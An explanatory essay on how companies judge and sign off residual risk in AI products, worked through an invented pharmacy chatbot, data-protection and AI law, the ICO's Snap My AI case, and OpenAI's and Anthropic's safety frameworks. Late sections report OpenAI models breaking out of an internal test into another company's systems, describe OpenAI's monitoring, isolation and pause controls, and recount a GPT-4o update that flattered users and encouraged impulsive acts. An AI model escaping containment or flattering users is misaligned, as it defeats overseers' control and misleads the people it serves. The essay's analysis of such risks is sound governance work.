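The pharmacy's chatbot would then more than halve the number of injuries. Most of the improvement comes from the tenth of customers who would otherwise have asked a general-purpose chatbot. The table is based on the assumption that such a chatbot is as dangerous as the pharmacy's own would be without the look-up and the filter. If the general-purpose chatbot's true rate were below about 40 per 100,000, the pharmacy's chatbot would cause more injuries than it prevented. Even if injuries fall overall, customers who would have asked a pharmacist face more than four times their previous risk, so the chain might do better to pass their questions to a pharmacist while the branch is open.

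| Standard | Result for 2.2 injuries a year | Data the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 3 a year | Passes on the best estimate, but the true figure could be higher | The number of injuries, with its uncertainty |
| As far as reasonably practicable | Fails until the chatbot asks about age | The cost and effect of each further precaution |
| Benefit against risk | Passes if the chatbot really gets 15 people to urgent care | Health benefits, and who receives them |
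| Comparison | Passes on average, fails for customers who would have asked a pharmacist | What customers would otherwise do, and how safe that is |

A company that chose its standard after seeing these results could justify almost any decision. A sensible rule for the pharmacy chain would be to set a risk ceiling in advance and take every reasonably practicable precaution even when the estimate is below it. Comparing the chatbot with its alternatives is still a useful check, because withholding a safer chatbot also hurts people. But the comparison requires data on other companies' products and on customers the chain has never observed, so it is the easiest of the four standards to manipulate.

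### Accepting a risk that other people bear

In business, accepting a risk usually means bearing it. A shop that doesn't insure its windows will pay for new ones if somebody breaks them. At the pharmacy, a manager signs for the dosing hazard and a customer's child goes to hospital. An argument that the company may accept such a risk needs roughly four premises:

1. The person who signs has the authority to do so.
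2. The company discloses the risk to the people who bear it.
3. Those people also receive the benefit.
4. They consent by choosing to use the product.

The first premise is true only in a limited sense. The chain can authorise a manager to commit its money and reputation, but it has no authority over customers' health to pass on. At most, the manager has authority to decide what the chain will offer.

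Disclosure is possible but rarely adequate. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't reveal that about 1 dosing question in 11,000 leads to medical care, or that a toddler is in more danger than an adult. Even the accurate number would be hard to use without the equivalent figure for people who read the packet instead.

The premises of benefit and consent may hold for an adult who asks about their own medication, but they are much weaker for other people. A toddler can't consent, and a parent can decide for the toddler only in the toddler's interests, which the parent can't judge without knowing the risk. Someone thinking of suicide may be least able to weigh the risk when it is greatest, and ticking a consent box a month earlier doesn't solve that. If a customer types in a partner's psychiatric diagnosis, the partner receives no notice and may get no benefit, but will suffer if someone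 steals the chats.

However, a strict requirement of consent would prohibit much of ordinary life. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and pharmacists dispense medicines by hand knowing that they sometimes make mistakes. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding condition, under which imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, are endangered by traffic but also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. By this test, the pharmacy's chatbot is easiest to justify for a parent with nobody else to ask at night. It is harder to justify for customers whom the chain has steered away from a safer pharmacist, and hardest for the partner.

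Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a policy's fairness by people's prospects beforehand or by the outcomes. Before launch, each customer has a tiny chance of injury and may have good reason to want the chatbot. But the chain can be about 89% sure that at least one person will be injured within a year, and that person will have gained little. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging such policies by each person's prospects beforehand. Critics reply that a company shouldn't discount an injury it can confidently predict merely because it doesn't yet know who will be injured.

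Frick's view seems more workable, since otherwise any service with enough users would be impossible to justify. But it supports the chain only if every group's prospects are good, including children's, and only if the chain's estimates are honest. The manager's signature also doesn't mean that the customers have consented. When the manager accepts the risk, the chain takes responsibility for imposing it, so it should be ready to compensate people who are hurt and to explain its decision to them.

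### Whether acceptable risks add up to an acceptable product

Suppose the pharmacy's log has 30 hazards, each expected to cause 2.2 injuries a year. Each hazard is below the ceiling of 3, but together they are expected to cause 66 injuries a year. Expected injuries add up even if the hazards aren't independent, but dependence affects how bad the worst year could be, because one failure, such as that of the leaflet database, could set off several hazards at once.

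If the ceiling applies to each row, a team can also meet it by splitting rows instead of reducing the risk. The dosing hazard scores 12 as a single row. If the team divided it equally among 100 medicines, each row would have 0.022 injuries a year and a score of 4, which is low. Even without the look-up and the filter, each medicine would score only 8, or medium. The chain should therefore set one ceiling for the whole product and divide it among the hazards. If the team then discovers a new hazard, it has to reduce another one or ask for a higher ceiling.

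Counting a benefit more than once can also distort the total. The benefit to the 15 people who reach urgent care might outweigh the dosing injuries. But if the team also weighed that benefit against the suicide hazard, and again against the exposure of stored chats, every row could pass even though the product did more harm than good. The team should count each benefit once, against all the harms together.

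Some harms, such as a poisoned child and a leaked diagnosis, can't be added together because they have no common unit, so someone has to judge the list of risks as a whole. That person should also check whether the same people face many of the risks. A customer with severe depression who takes several medicines faces all three of the pharmacy's main hazards. Their total risk might be unacceptable even if each hazard seems acceptable for the average customer.

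### Who signs

The US military lets more senior people accept greater risks. A Defense Department instruction of January 2015, quoted in slides published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, uses the four risk levels of the safety standard MIL-STD-882E:

| Risk | Who may accept it | Whether the user representative must formally agree |
|---|---|---|
| High | The Component Acquisition Executive, who heads procurement for a service such as the Army | Yes |
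| Serious | An official at the level of Program Executive Officer, who oversees several programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The program manager | No |

The user representative speaks for the people exposed and must be of similar rank to the person accepting the risk. This partly answers the objection that a company can't consent for its users, since somebody on the users' side can refuse. Other NDIA slides show that since March 2007 the department has required acceptance before it exposes anyone to the risk. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes a passage of the standard that requires someone to accept the revised risk if accident reports or user feedback later show that it is higher or lower than expected.

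Senior people can usually delay a launch or pay for another control, and they may have less at stake in a particular product's launch date. But they know less about how the product works, and a team can choose who signs by adjusting the risk rating. The military matrix rates a catastrophic but improbable accident as only medium, so a program manager could accept that risk without the user representative's formal agreement.

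The pharmacy chain could let the product manager accept low and medium risks, the chief pharmacist high ones, and the chief executive very high ones. The dosing hazard scores 12, which is high, so the chief pharmacist would have to sign. If the team split that row into 100, one for each medicine, each row would score low enough for the product manager to sign, which is another reason to rate the whole product. The chain could also ask a patients' organisation to act as the user representative, but this would achieve little unless the organisation's refusal could stop the launch.

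Western Australia's government instead refers some projects to an advisory board. Under its AI Assurance Framework (WA Government, 2025), an agency assesses its own project and a named executive, the AI Accountable Officer, approves the assessment. The project also goes to the state's AI Advisory Board if any residual risk is mid-range or higher, or if the project receives money from a particular state fund or costs more than A$5 million. The board's independent technical and ethical experts can recommend further controls.

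The board's advice isn't binding, and the agency may carry on with the project during the review. If projects had to wait, a board that meets occasionally would delay many harmless ones. But with a public chatbot, the board could recommend a missing control after people had been hurt. Agencies also rate residual risk "in consideration of" their planned controls, so counting a filter that hasn't been built could lower the rating enough that the project never goes to the board. The framework does require a new assessment before launch and another once the system is in use.

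### What the law adds as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act is unusual in making acceptability a legal test. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", so a company can't assess hazards only one by one. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

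The quoted words don't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or by what standard. The provider runs the risk management, so it will presumably judge first. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the European Commission's original approach unworkable. They supported amendments that would bring in reasonableness, the balance of costs and benefits, more involvement of affected people and guidance from regulators. The final Act softened the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" to what is technically feasible, but still gives no number or formula. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains the Act's controls through the principles of precaution and proportionality. These can conflict, because precaution favours acting on a suspected danger before anyone has proved it, while proportionality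 limits how much the law may demand in response.

No provider has to meet this test yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, The National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. A chatbot that answers general questions about medicines would probably belong to neither group unless it counted as a medical device.

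Data-protection law already applies to the pharmacy's stored chats if the chain operates in Britain or the EU. A company must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. According to *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), the assessment must describe the use of the data, show that this use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. If the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", the company must consult the regulator before it starts.

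Those words could easily mean inherent risk, in which case a company would have to consult even if its controls worked perfectly. The ICO applied them to residual risk, and found no duty to consult over an assessment that rated several risks high before controls and none high afterwards. A company can therefore avoid consultation by rating its controls as effective enough. The EU's rule has the same wording. Proposed changes to EU data-protection law were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

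On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to face the strictest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law under which the Commission is investigating X over Grok. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. It must assess and reduce risks to society from illegal content, as well as risks to children, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. These duties depend on the number of users, so they wouldn't apply to the pharmacy's much smaller chatbot, however dangerous it was.

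California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use one must document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) requires the company to summarise its test results for physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must also explain its methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify running no other tests.

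The company must then "reasonably mitigate" any risk to children it has identified. An earlier version of the bill would also have required the company to ensure that the chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of these harms. Lawmakers dropped that duty, so the law now regulates the company's precautions more directly than the risk that remains. An independent auditor must check compliance by 2029 or before the chatbot's first public release, whichever is later, and every two years after that. An audit is also due before the company releases a substantial modification if its assessment shows an increased risk to children.

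A company that excludes children avoids most of these duties, but it must determine users' ages, and asking them to declare that they are adults isn't enough. The law may cover some general-purpose chatbots but exempts customer-service bots (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The pharmacy's chatbot would probably be exempt, even though parents will ask it about children's doses every day.

### Snap's My AI

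Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers to its messaging app Snapchat on 27 February 2023, and opened it to every UK user on 19 April. In the weeks between, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. Snap completed its first data protection assessment three days before the launch and revised it three times by the end of May.

In all four versions of its risk assessment, Snap rated the danger to teenagers as "probable" in likelihood, "significant" in severity and "high" overall. It still rated the residual risk "high" after controls, and wrote "accepted" in the next column. It didn't consult the ICO, although a high residual risk should have led it to do so.

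In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken the law on both assessment and consultation, and proposed to stop the company using UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment. Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the risk to teenagers had been judged medium at meetings in the days before launch, but that staff had recorded this wrongly and copied the error into each new version of the assessment. The ICO accepted the explanation, but remarked that such an important error had survived four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

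The mistake was easy to miss because the assessments gave no reasons. If a table contains only the word "high", a reader can't tell whether it should have been "medium". Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November 2023, and the ICO found that this one met the legal requirements:

| Subject | What the ICO criticised in earlier versions | What the fifth version contained |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | No adequate account of how advertising used people's messages, or how long Snap kept each kind of data | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, each did, with storage periods |
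| Ratings | Single words without reasons | Seven general risks, each with reasons for its likelihood, severity and residual level |
| Teenagers | Risks called "compounded", but no extra measures in the first two versions | A separate assessment against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code, with measures for teenagers |
| Controls | Internal policies that supposedly almost eliminated a privacy risk, with no explanation of how | Named measures, their expected effects, and the alternatives that Snap had rejected |

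Another criticism concerned a notice that told people, when they first used My AI, not to share confidential or sensitive information. The first three versions of the assessment relied on this notice as a control. Snap later moved the instruction to a support page, where presumably fewer people would see it, and didn't explain why in the assessment. It revised the notice in December 2023.

In the fifth version, Snap still accepted some substantial risks. It rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content, including advertisements, as high before controls and medium afterwards. The controls included telling OpenAI's model whether the user was under 18 and letting parents see whether their child was using My AI. Snap rated the risk from sensitive information that users typed in as medium both before and after controls. The assessment still passed with these ratings because the law required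 Snap to assess the risks and plan measures against them, and to consult the regulator only if a high risk remained.

The ICO was careful not to endorse Snap's conclusions. Snap had argued, for example, that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with older search services. The ICO treated this argument as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but it didn't decide whether the argument was right. It also didn't decide whether Snap was keeping data for too long or had a lawful basis for using it. The pass therefore isn't evidence that My AI was safe for teenagers, and the ICO's decision doesn't report any test of how well Snap's measures for teenagers worked.

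By the time Snap produced the fifth version, every UK user had been able to use My AI for seven months. The ICO issued no fine or enforcement notice, although ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". That outcome gives a company little reason to put more effort into its first assessment. Snap could have avoided the investigation's central confusion if, before launch, one person had asked why Snap was accepting a high risk to children and written down the answer.

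## The decision to deploy, limit or withhold a product

Suppose the pharmacy chain's launch is a month away. Pharmacists have tested the look-up and the filter together, and the results support the estimate of 2.2 dosing injuries a year. Engineers have built the crisis routing, but nobody has tested it. The supplier still hasn't shown that it deletes its copies of chats. The dosing hazard and the stored chats each score 12, and the suicide hazard scores at least 10, so all three rate as high. These details are invented, like the rest of the example.

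The ratings determine who has to sign, but the chief pharmacist still has at least six options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Every remaining risk is acceptable on present evidence | A menu of fixed pages about opening hours |
| Release on conditions | The remaining work can safely happen after launch | The supplier's deletion records are due within 30 days |
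| Narrow the scope | One use or group accounts for much of the risk | The chatbot gives no doses for children |
| Release in stages | Real use may reveal unexpected problems, and early ones would be reversible | Only 5% of website visitors see the chatbot at first |
| Hold | A specific piece of missing evidence could change the answer | The launch waits for a test of crisis routing |
| Abandon | No practicable change would make the risk acceptable | Nobody can staff the crisis transfers |

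A staged release limits the damage from a hazard that nobody listed, but it provides little evidence about rare harms. If 5% of visitors had access, the chatbot would answer about 100 dosing questions a month. An average of 0.18 unsafe answers a month would reach customers if both controls worked as expected, and 0.6 without the filter. In either case, even a pharmacist who read all 100 answers would usually find no unsafe ones. A staged release is much better at revealing frequent problems, such as customers writing in a language that nobody tested.

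People also lose a product's benefits while it is withheld. If the earlier comparison with packets, pharmacists and general-purpose chatbots is right, the pharmacy's chatbot prevents 2.6 injuries a year, so a month's delay would lead to about 0.2 additional injuries. That delay is worth accepting to find out whether anyone answers when a suicidal customer asks for help, but slightly more precise dosing figures would not justify waiting another year.

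### From a hazard to a pass mark

When a team puts a product on hold, it has to decide in advance which test results would allow the launch. It starts by listing the assumptions behind the residual risk rating. For the suicide hazard, the rating assumes that the software recognises 80% of suicidal customers, that 60% of those accept a transfer, and that staff answer 90% of the transfers. The team then writes a test for each assumption it can check before launch.

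| Hazard | Test | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't recognise a suicidal customer | 200 messages, half of them veiled, written with clinicians and people who have been suicidal | The chatbot offers no transfer | At most 30 failures |
| Nobody answers a transfer | 60 test transfers over four weeks, including nights and weekends | No person replies within two minutes | At most 1 failure |
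| A parent receives a child's dose from a chatbot meant only for adults' doses | 300 questions about children, a third of which don't mention the child | The chatbot states a dose | At most 20 failures |

The first pass mark requires the software to recognise 170 of the 200 messages, or 85%, although the claim is only 80%. The pass mark is higher because software can score above its true rate by luck. Software with a true rate of 80% would reach 170 about 4% of the time, while software with a true rate of 90% would almost always pass. If the team set the pass mark at 80%, software slightly worse than claimed would pass nearly half the time.

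The team can't test before launch whether 60% of people in crisis will accept a transfer, because volunteers pretending to be in crisis may not react the same way. The chain has to measure the acceptance rate after launch.

A limit on the failure rate can still allow some terrible individual answers. The team can therefore add a rule that a single answer of a certain kind stops the launch, such as one that tells someone who wants to die how much of a medicine would kill them. If 200 trials produce no such answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, so the team still needs the other evidence.

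If the team chose the pass mark after the test, it could easily decide that 35 failures was close enough. Repeating a failed test also makes it less reliable, because software with a 4% chance of passing by luck has nearly a one in five chance of passing at least once in five attempts. And if engineers have seen the 200 test messages, they may fix the software's responses to those without improving its responses to any others. The team should allow a retest only after a real change to the software, and with new messages.

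### What a condition needs

"Launch, but monitor dosing answers closely" is a weak condition because nobody could show that the chain had broken it. A usable condition has an owner, a date, evidence that would satisfy it, and a consequence if the evidence doesn't arrive. Teams most often leave out the consequence. Without one, a team that misses the deadline sets a new one, and customers continue to bear the risk.

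The consequence of an unmet condition should take effect unless somebody decides otherwise. If the chatbot will go offline on day 31 unless the supplier's deletion records have arrived, the owner has a strong reason to get them. If taking it offline requires a new decision, someone will have to argue for withdrawing a product that customers already use.

Some conditions must be met before launch. To identify them, the team should ask what would happen to customers if a condition were still unmet at its deadline. If the chain goes thirty days without proof of deletion, it can reduce the risk in the meantime by removing names and addresses from messages before sending them to the supplier. But if nobody answers crisis transfers for thirty days, someone could die, so those transfers have to work before launch.

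### The pharmacy's decision

The chief pharmacist decides to exclude doses for children and to delay the launch until the crisis routing passes its tests. The chatbot will ask who will take the medicine and how old they are before it gives any dose. If the patient is under 18 or the customer doesn't answer, it won't give a dose. This exclusion is a control, so it needs the test in the table above.

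Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 monthly dosing questions concern children, and that these lead to 1.2 of the 2.2 injuries expected each year. If the exclusion blocks nine in ten of these questions, about 0.1 of those injuries remain, and the chatbot's total falls to 1.1 a year. But the chatbot would turn away 6,480 questions from parents a year. Customers without the chatbot average 20 injuries per 100,000 questions, so these parents could expect about 1.3. The combined total would be 2.4, slightly more than the original 2.2, and the injuries following the blocked questions would not appear in the chain's log.

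The exclusion therefore makes sense only if parents get help elsewhere. During opening hours, the chatbot will connect them to a pharmacist, and at night to a medical phone line. If four in five get through and receive advice as safe as a pharmacist's, the total falls to about 1.5 injuries a year:

1.1 from the chatbot + 0.1 from pharmacists' errors + 0.3 among parents who don't get through = 1.5

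Uncertainty in the baseline test put the earlier estimate between 1 and 4. The same uncertainty now gives a range of roughly 0.9 to 2.4, all below the chain's ceiling of 3. Children are probably at more risk than the average customer whichever source their parents use, so the chain should check these figures once it has records of the transfers.

The decision also has three conditions:

| Condition | Owner | Due | Evidence | If the evidence is missing |
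|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier deletes its copies of chats | Head of data protection | 30 days after launch | Deletion records that an auditor has checked | The chatbot goes offline |
| Suicidal customers accept transfers | Chief pharmacist | 60 days after launch | At least half of those offered a transfer accept it | The chain takes the chatbot offline and redesigns the offer |
| The filter checks every dosing answer | Head of engineering | From launch | Matching daily counts of answers and checks | The chatbot stops giving doses |

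The chain decides against a staged launch. If it started with 5% of visitors, only about six customers a month would be offered a transfer, so checking the second condition would take years.

Finally, the decision names the events that reopen the assessment:

- **A new model version.** The team repeats all the tests before switching. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the team also runs a fixed set of questions every day to detect a change.
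- **New users.** Examples are a launch in another language, a link from a school's website, or a partner company that puts the chatbot in its own app.
- **An incident.** One injury that the chatbot may have contributed to is enough. If it may have contributed to a death, the chain suspends the relevant function while it investigates.
- **A bad sample.** A pharmacist reads 300 dosing answers a month, and three unsafe ones reopen the assessment. If everything works, this gives a false alarm about one month in fifty. It would detect a broken filter only about one month in four, so the chain still needs the daily counts.
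- **Six months without any of these.** Gradual changes in what customers ask may not cause an incident.

### OpenAI's rules for whole models

Developers of the most capable models make a similar decision about each model, but they consider much larger harms. OpenAI has changed its rules several times since 2023, and each change affected what it counts as risk before and after controls.

| Date | Closest equivalent of inherent risk | Closest equivalent of residual risk | Rule |
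|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Risk level before mitigation | Risk level after mitigation, on the same scale | Deploy only at "medium" or below after mitigation |
| April 2025 | Whether the model's capabilities reach "High" or "Critical" | A written judgement about the safeguards | Deploy a High model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| May 2026 | One of three risk tiers | Risk judged against an acceptable level, with a safety margin | Don't deploy above that level, and record why the risk is acceptable |
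| August 2026 | Capabilities during training as well | What remains after monitoring, alignment and security measures | Require stronger evidence throughout training |
| November 2026 | The model as it enters each of three stages | A separate judgement at each stage | Review the model and its safeguards before the next stage |

The first version, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited both deployment and further development according to a model's risk level. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological ones, persuasion, and model autonomy. The highest of the four ratings became the model's overall level. If that level was still high after mitigation, OpenAI could continue developing the model but could not deploy it. OpenAI (2025) described the resulting scorecard as measuring outcomes "both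 before and after safety measures are applied".

This resembled the method in a hazard log. If two models were both rated medium after mitigation but only one had been rated high before it, a reader would know which depended more on its safeguards. However, the ratings mainly described what a model could help someone do, and OpenAI didn't estimate how often anyone would do it. In biology and cybersecurity, the rating after mitigation had also never been decisive. When OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, it explained that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in those areas.

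OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because they weren't used in practice. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new one. For example, a model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological threat. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, so the result resembles an inherent risk rating.

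If a model is rated High, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the severe harm could happen, match each to safeguards, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assess the residual risk. They also choose how effective each safeguard must be. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest other conditions or better safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

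OpenAI thus went from rating residual risk to arguing that it had been sufficiently minimized. An argument can be more informative than a rating, since Snap's assessments of My AI had shown how little a reader can learn from the single word "high". But OpenAI also lost the fixed limit in its 2023 rule, which clearly barred the release of a model rated high after mitigation. "Sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, so two reasonable advisers could read the same report and disagree about whether the standard is met.

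The 2025 framework also introduced a form of the comparison standard. The advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. A company can defend this by arguing that its own restraint achieves little once the same help is available elsewhere, but each company that reasons this way makes it easier for the next to do the same.

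### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework "remains the foundation". The new one covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts capabilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. It also restores the company's formal decision to accept or refuse residual risk, which takes account of both the scale and the probability of harm.

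Two of OpenAI's practices would be useful in any product assessment. It applies a safety margin, so it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The pharmacy's list of events that reopen the assessment serves the same purpose as these conditions.

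For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Further training, new integrations or a serious incident could do this. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, with exceptions such as when it plans to release a more capable model within a month. However, OpenAI doesn't publish a numerical level of acceptable risk, so outsiders can't check whether a model's risk is below it.

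Both frameworks dealt mainly with deployment. This focus became inadequate in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

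OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend, throughout training. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Staff are expected to pause an activity if it triggers an alert for a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Training therefore carries its own residual risk, which someone has to judge before a product exists.

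The 2025 framework required OpenAI to have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, and to halt development until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company was still preparing the new version. By then it had put Astra under its strictest security requirements and paused many tasks, though some training continued. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether those requirements counted as a standard for Critical models, which was left to OpenAI to judge.

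On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and would need stronger safeguards for release. A week later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) described a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use of Astra. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also promised that the company would slow or stop systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard.

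In late September, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model is some evidence that a company follows its own rules, though one case can't show how many other models it should have withheld.

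OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them equally rigorous for AI is difficult. Unlike a row in a hazard log, a safety case has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. The pharmacy's log might list a filter and a test result, but a safety case would also have to explain why that test represents real customers.

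OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An advisory group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

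OpenAI relies on different controls at each stage. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so isolation offers less protection. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. After public release, some people deliberately misuse the model, so OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts.

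The same model can therefore have three different residual risks. Rating each one separately is more accurate than giving the model a single rating, for the same reason that a product assessment covers the whole system. But a good result at one stage is only partial evidence for the next. If a model behaved well in isolation, where it couldn't reach the company's source code, the company still doesn't know what it would do with access.

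### Anthropic's approach and outside ratings

Many other developers use capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found them in nine companies' policies in 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A numerical limit is easier to check, but it may not measure the danger that matters.

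Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report explains how its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the current safeguards relate to each other, and assesses the overall risk. Outside experts review the report in some circumstances. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, so some of the stricter measures aren't conditions on Anthropic's own releases.

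Compared with a review of each model, a regular report makes it easier to notice risks that build up across several models or come from use inside the company. It is less suited to deciding on one launch, because a much stronger model may be ready between two reports. A company that relied on the schedule alone could release a model that its latest assessment did not cover.

Researchers have rated these frameworks, mostly by comparing the written policies with practices in other dangerous industries. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies on 65 criteria for how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company stated a numerical risk tolerance or the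 capability at which it would pause development.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight companies in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

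Both ratings predate OpenAI's changes in 2026, and both depend on which criteria the raters chose. A company could also score well for a policy it ignored, or badly for sound practices it hadn't published. The missing risk tolerance is a stronger criticism than any of the percentages, because readers can confirm it from the documents. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 still lacks a risk tolerance.

Sam Coggins and colleagues analysed the wording of OpenAI's 2025 framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They classified what the text requires, encourages, discourages or allows, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that it calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to deploy models with dangerous capabilities. The narrow coverage is partly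 deliberate, since the framework concerns only severe harm. The criticism of the chief executive's authority is harder to answer, because the framework's advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, about ten days after publishing its new Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour fell far below the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths, and OpenAI had just moved persuasion out of the framework, so the decision to launch depended on the company's ordinary product review.

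In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The review had included automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on checks by expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users.

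The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company weighed the positive results against the testers' unease and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

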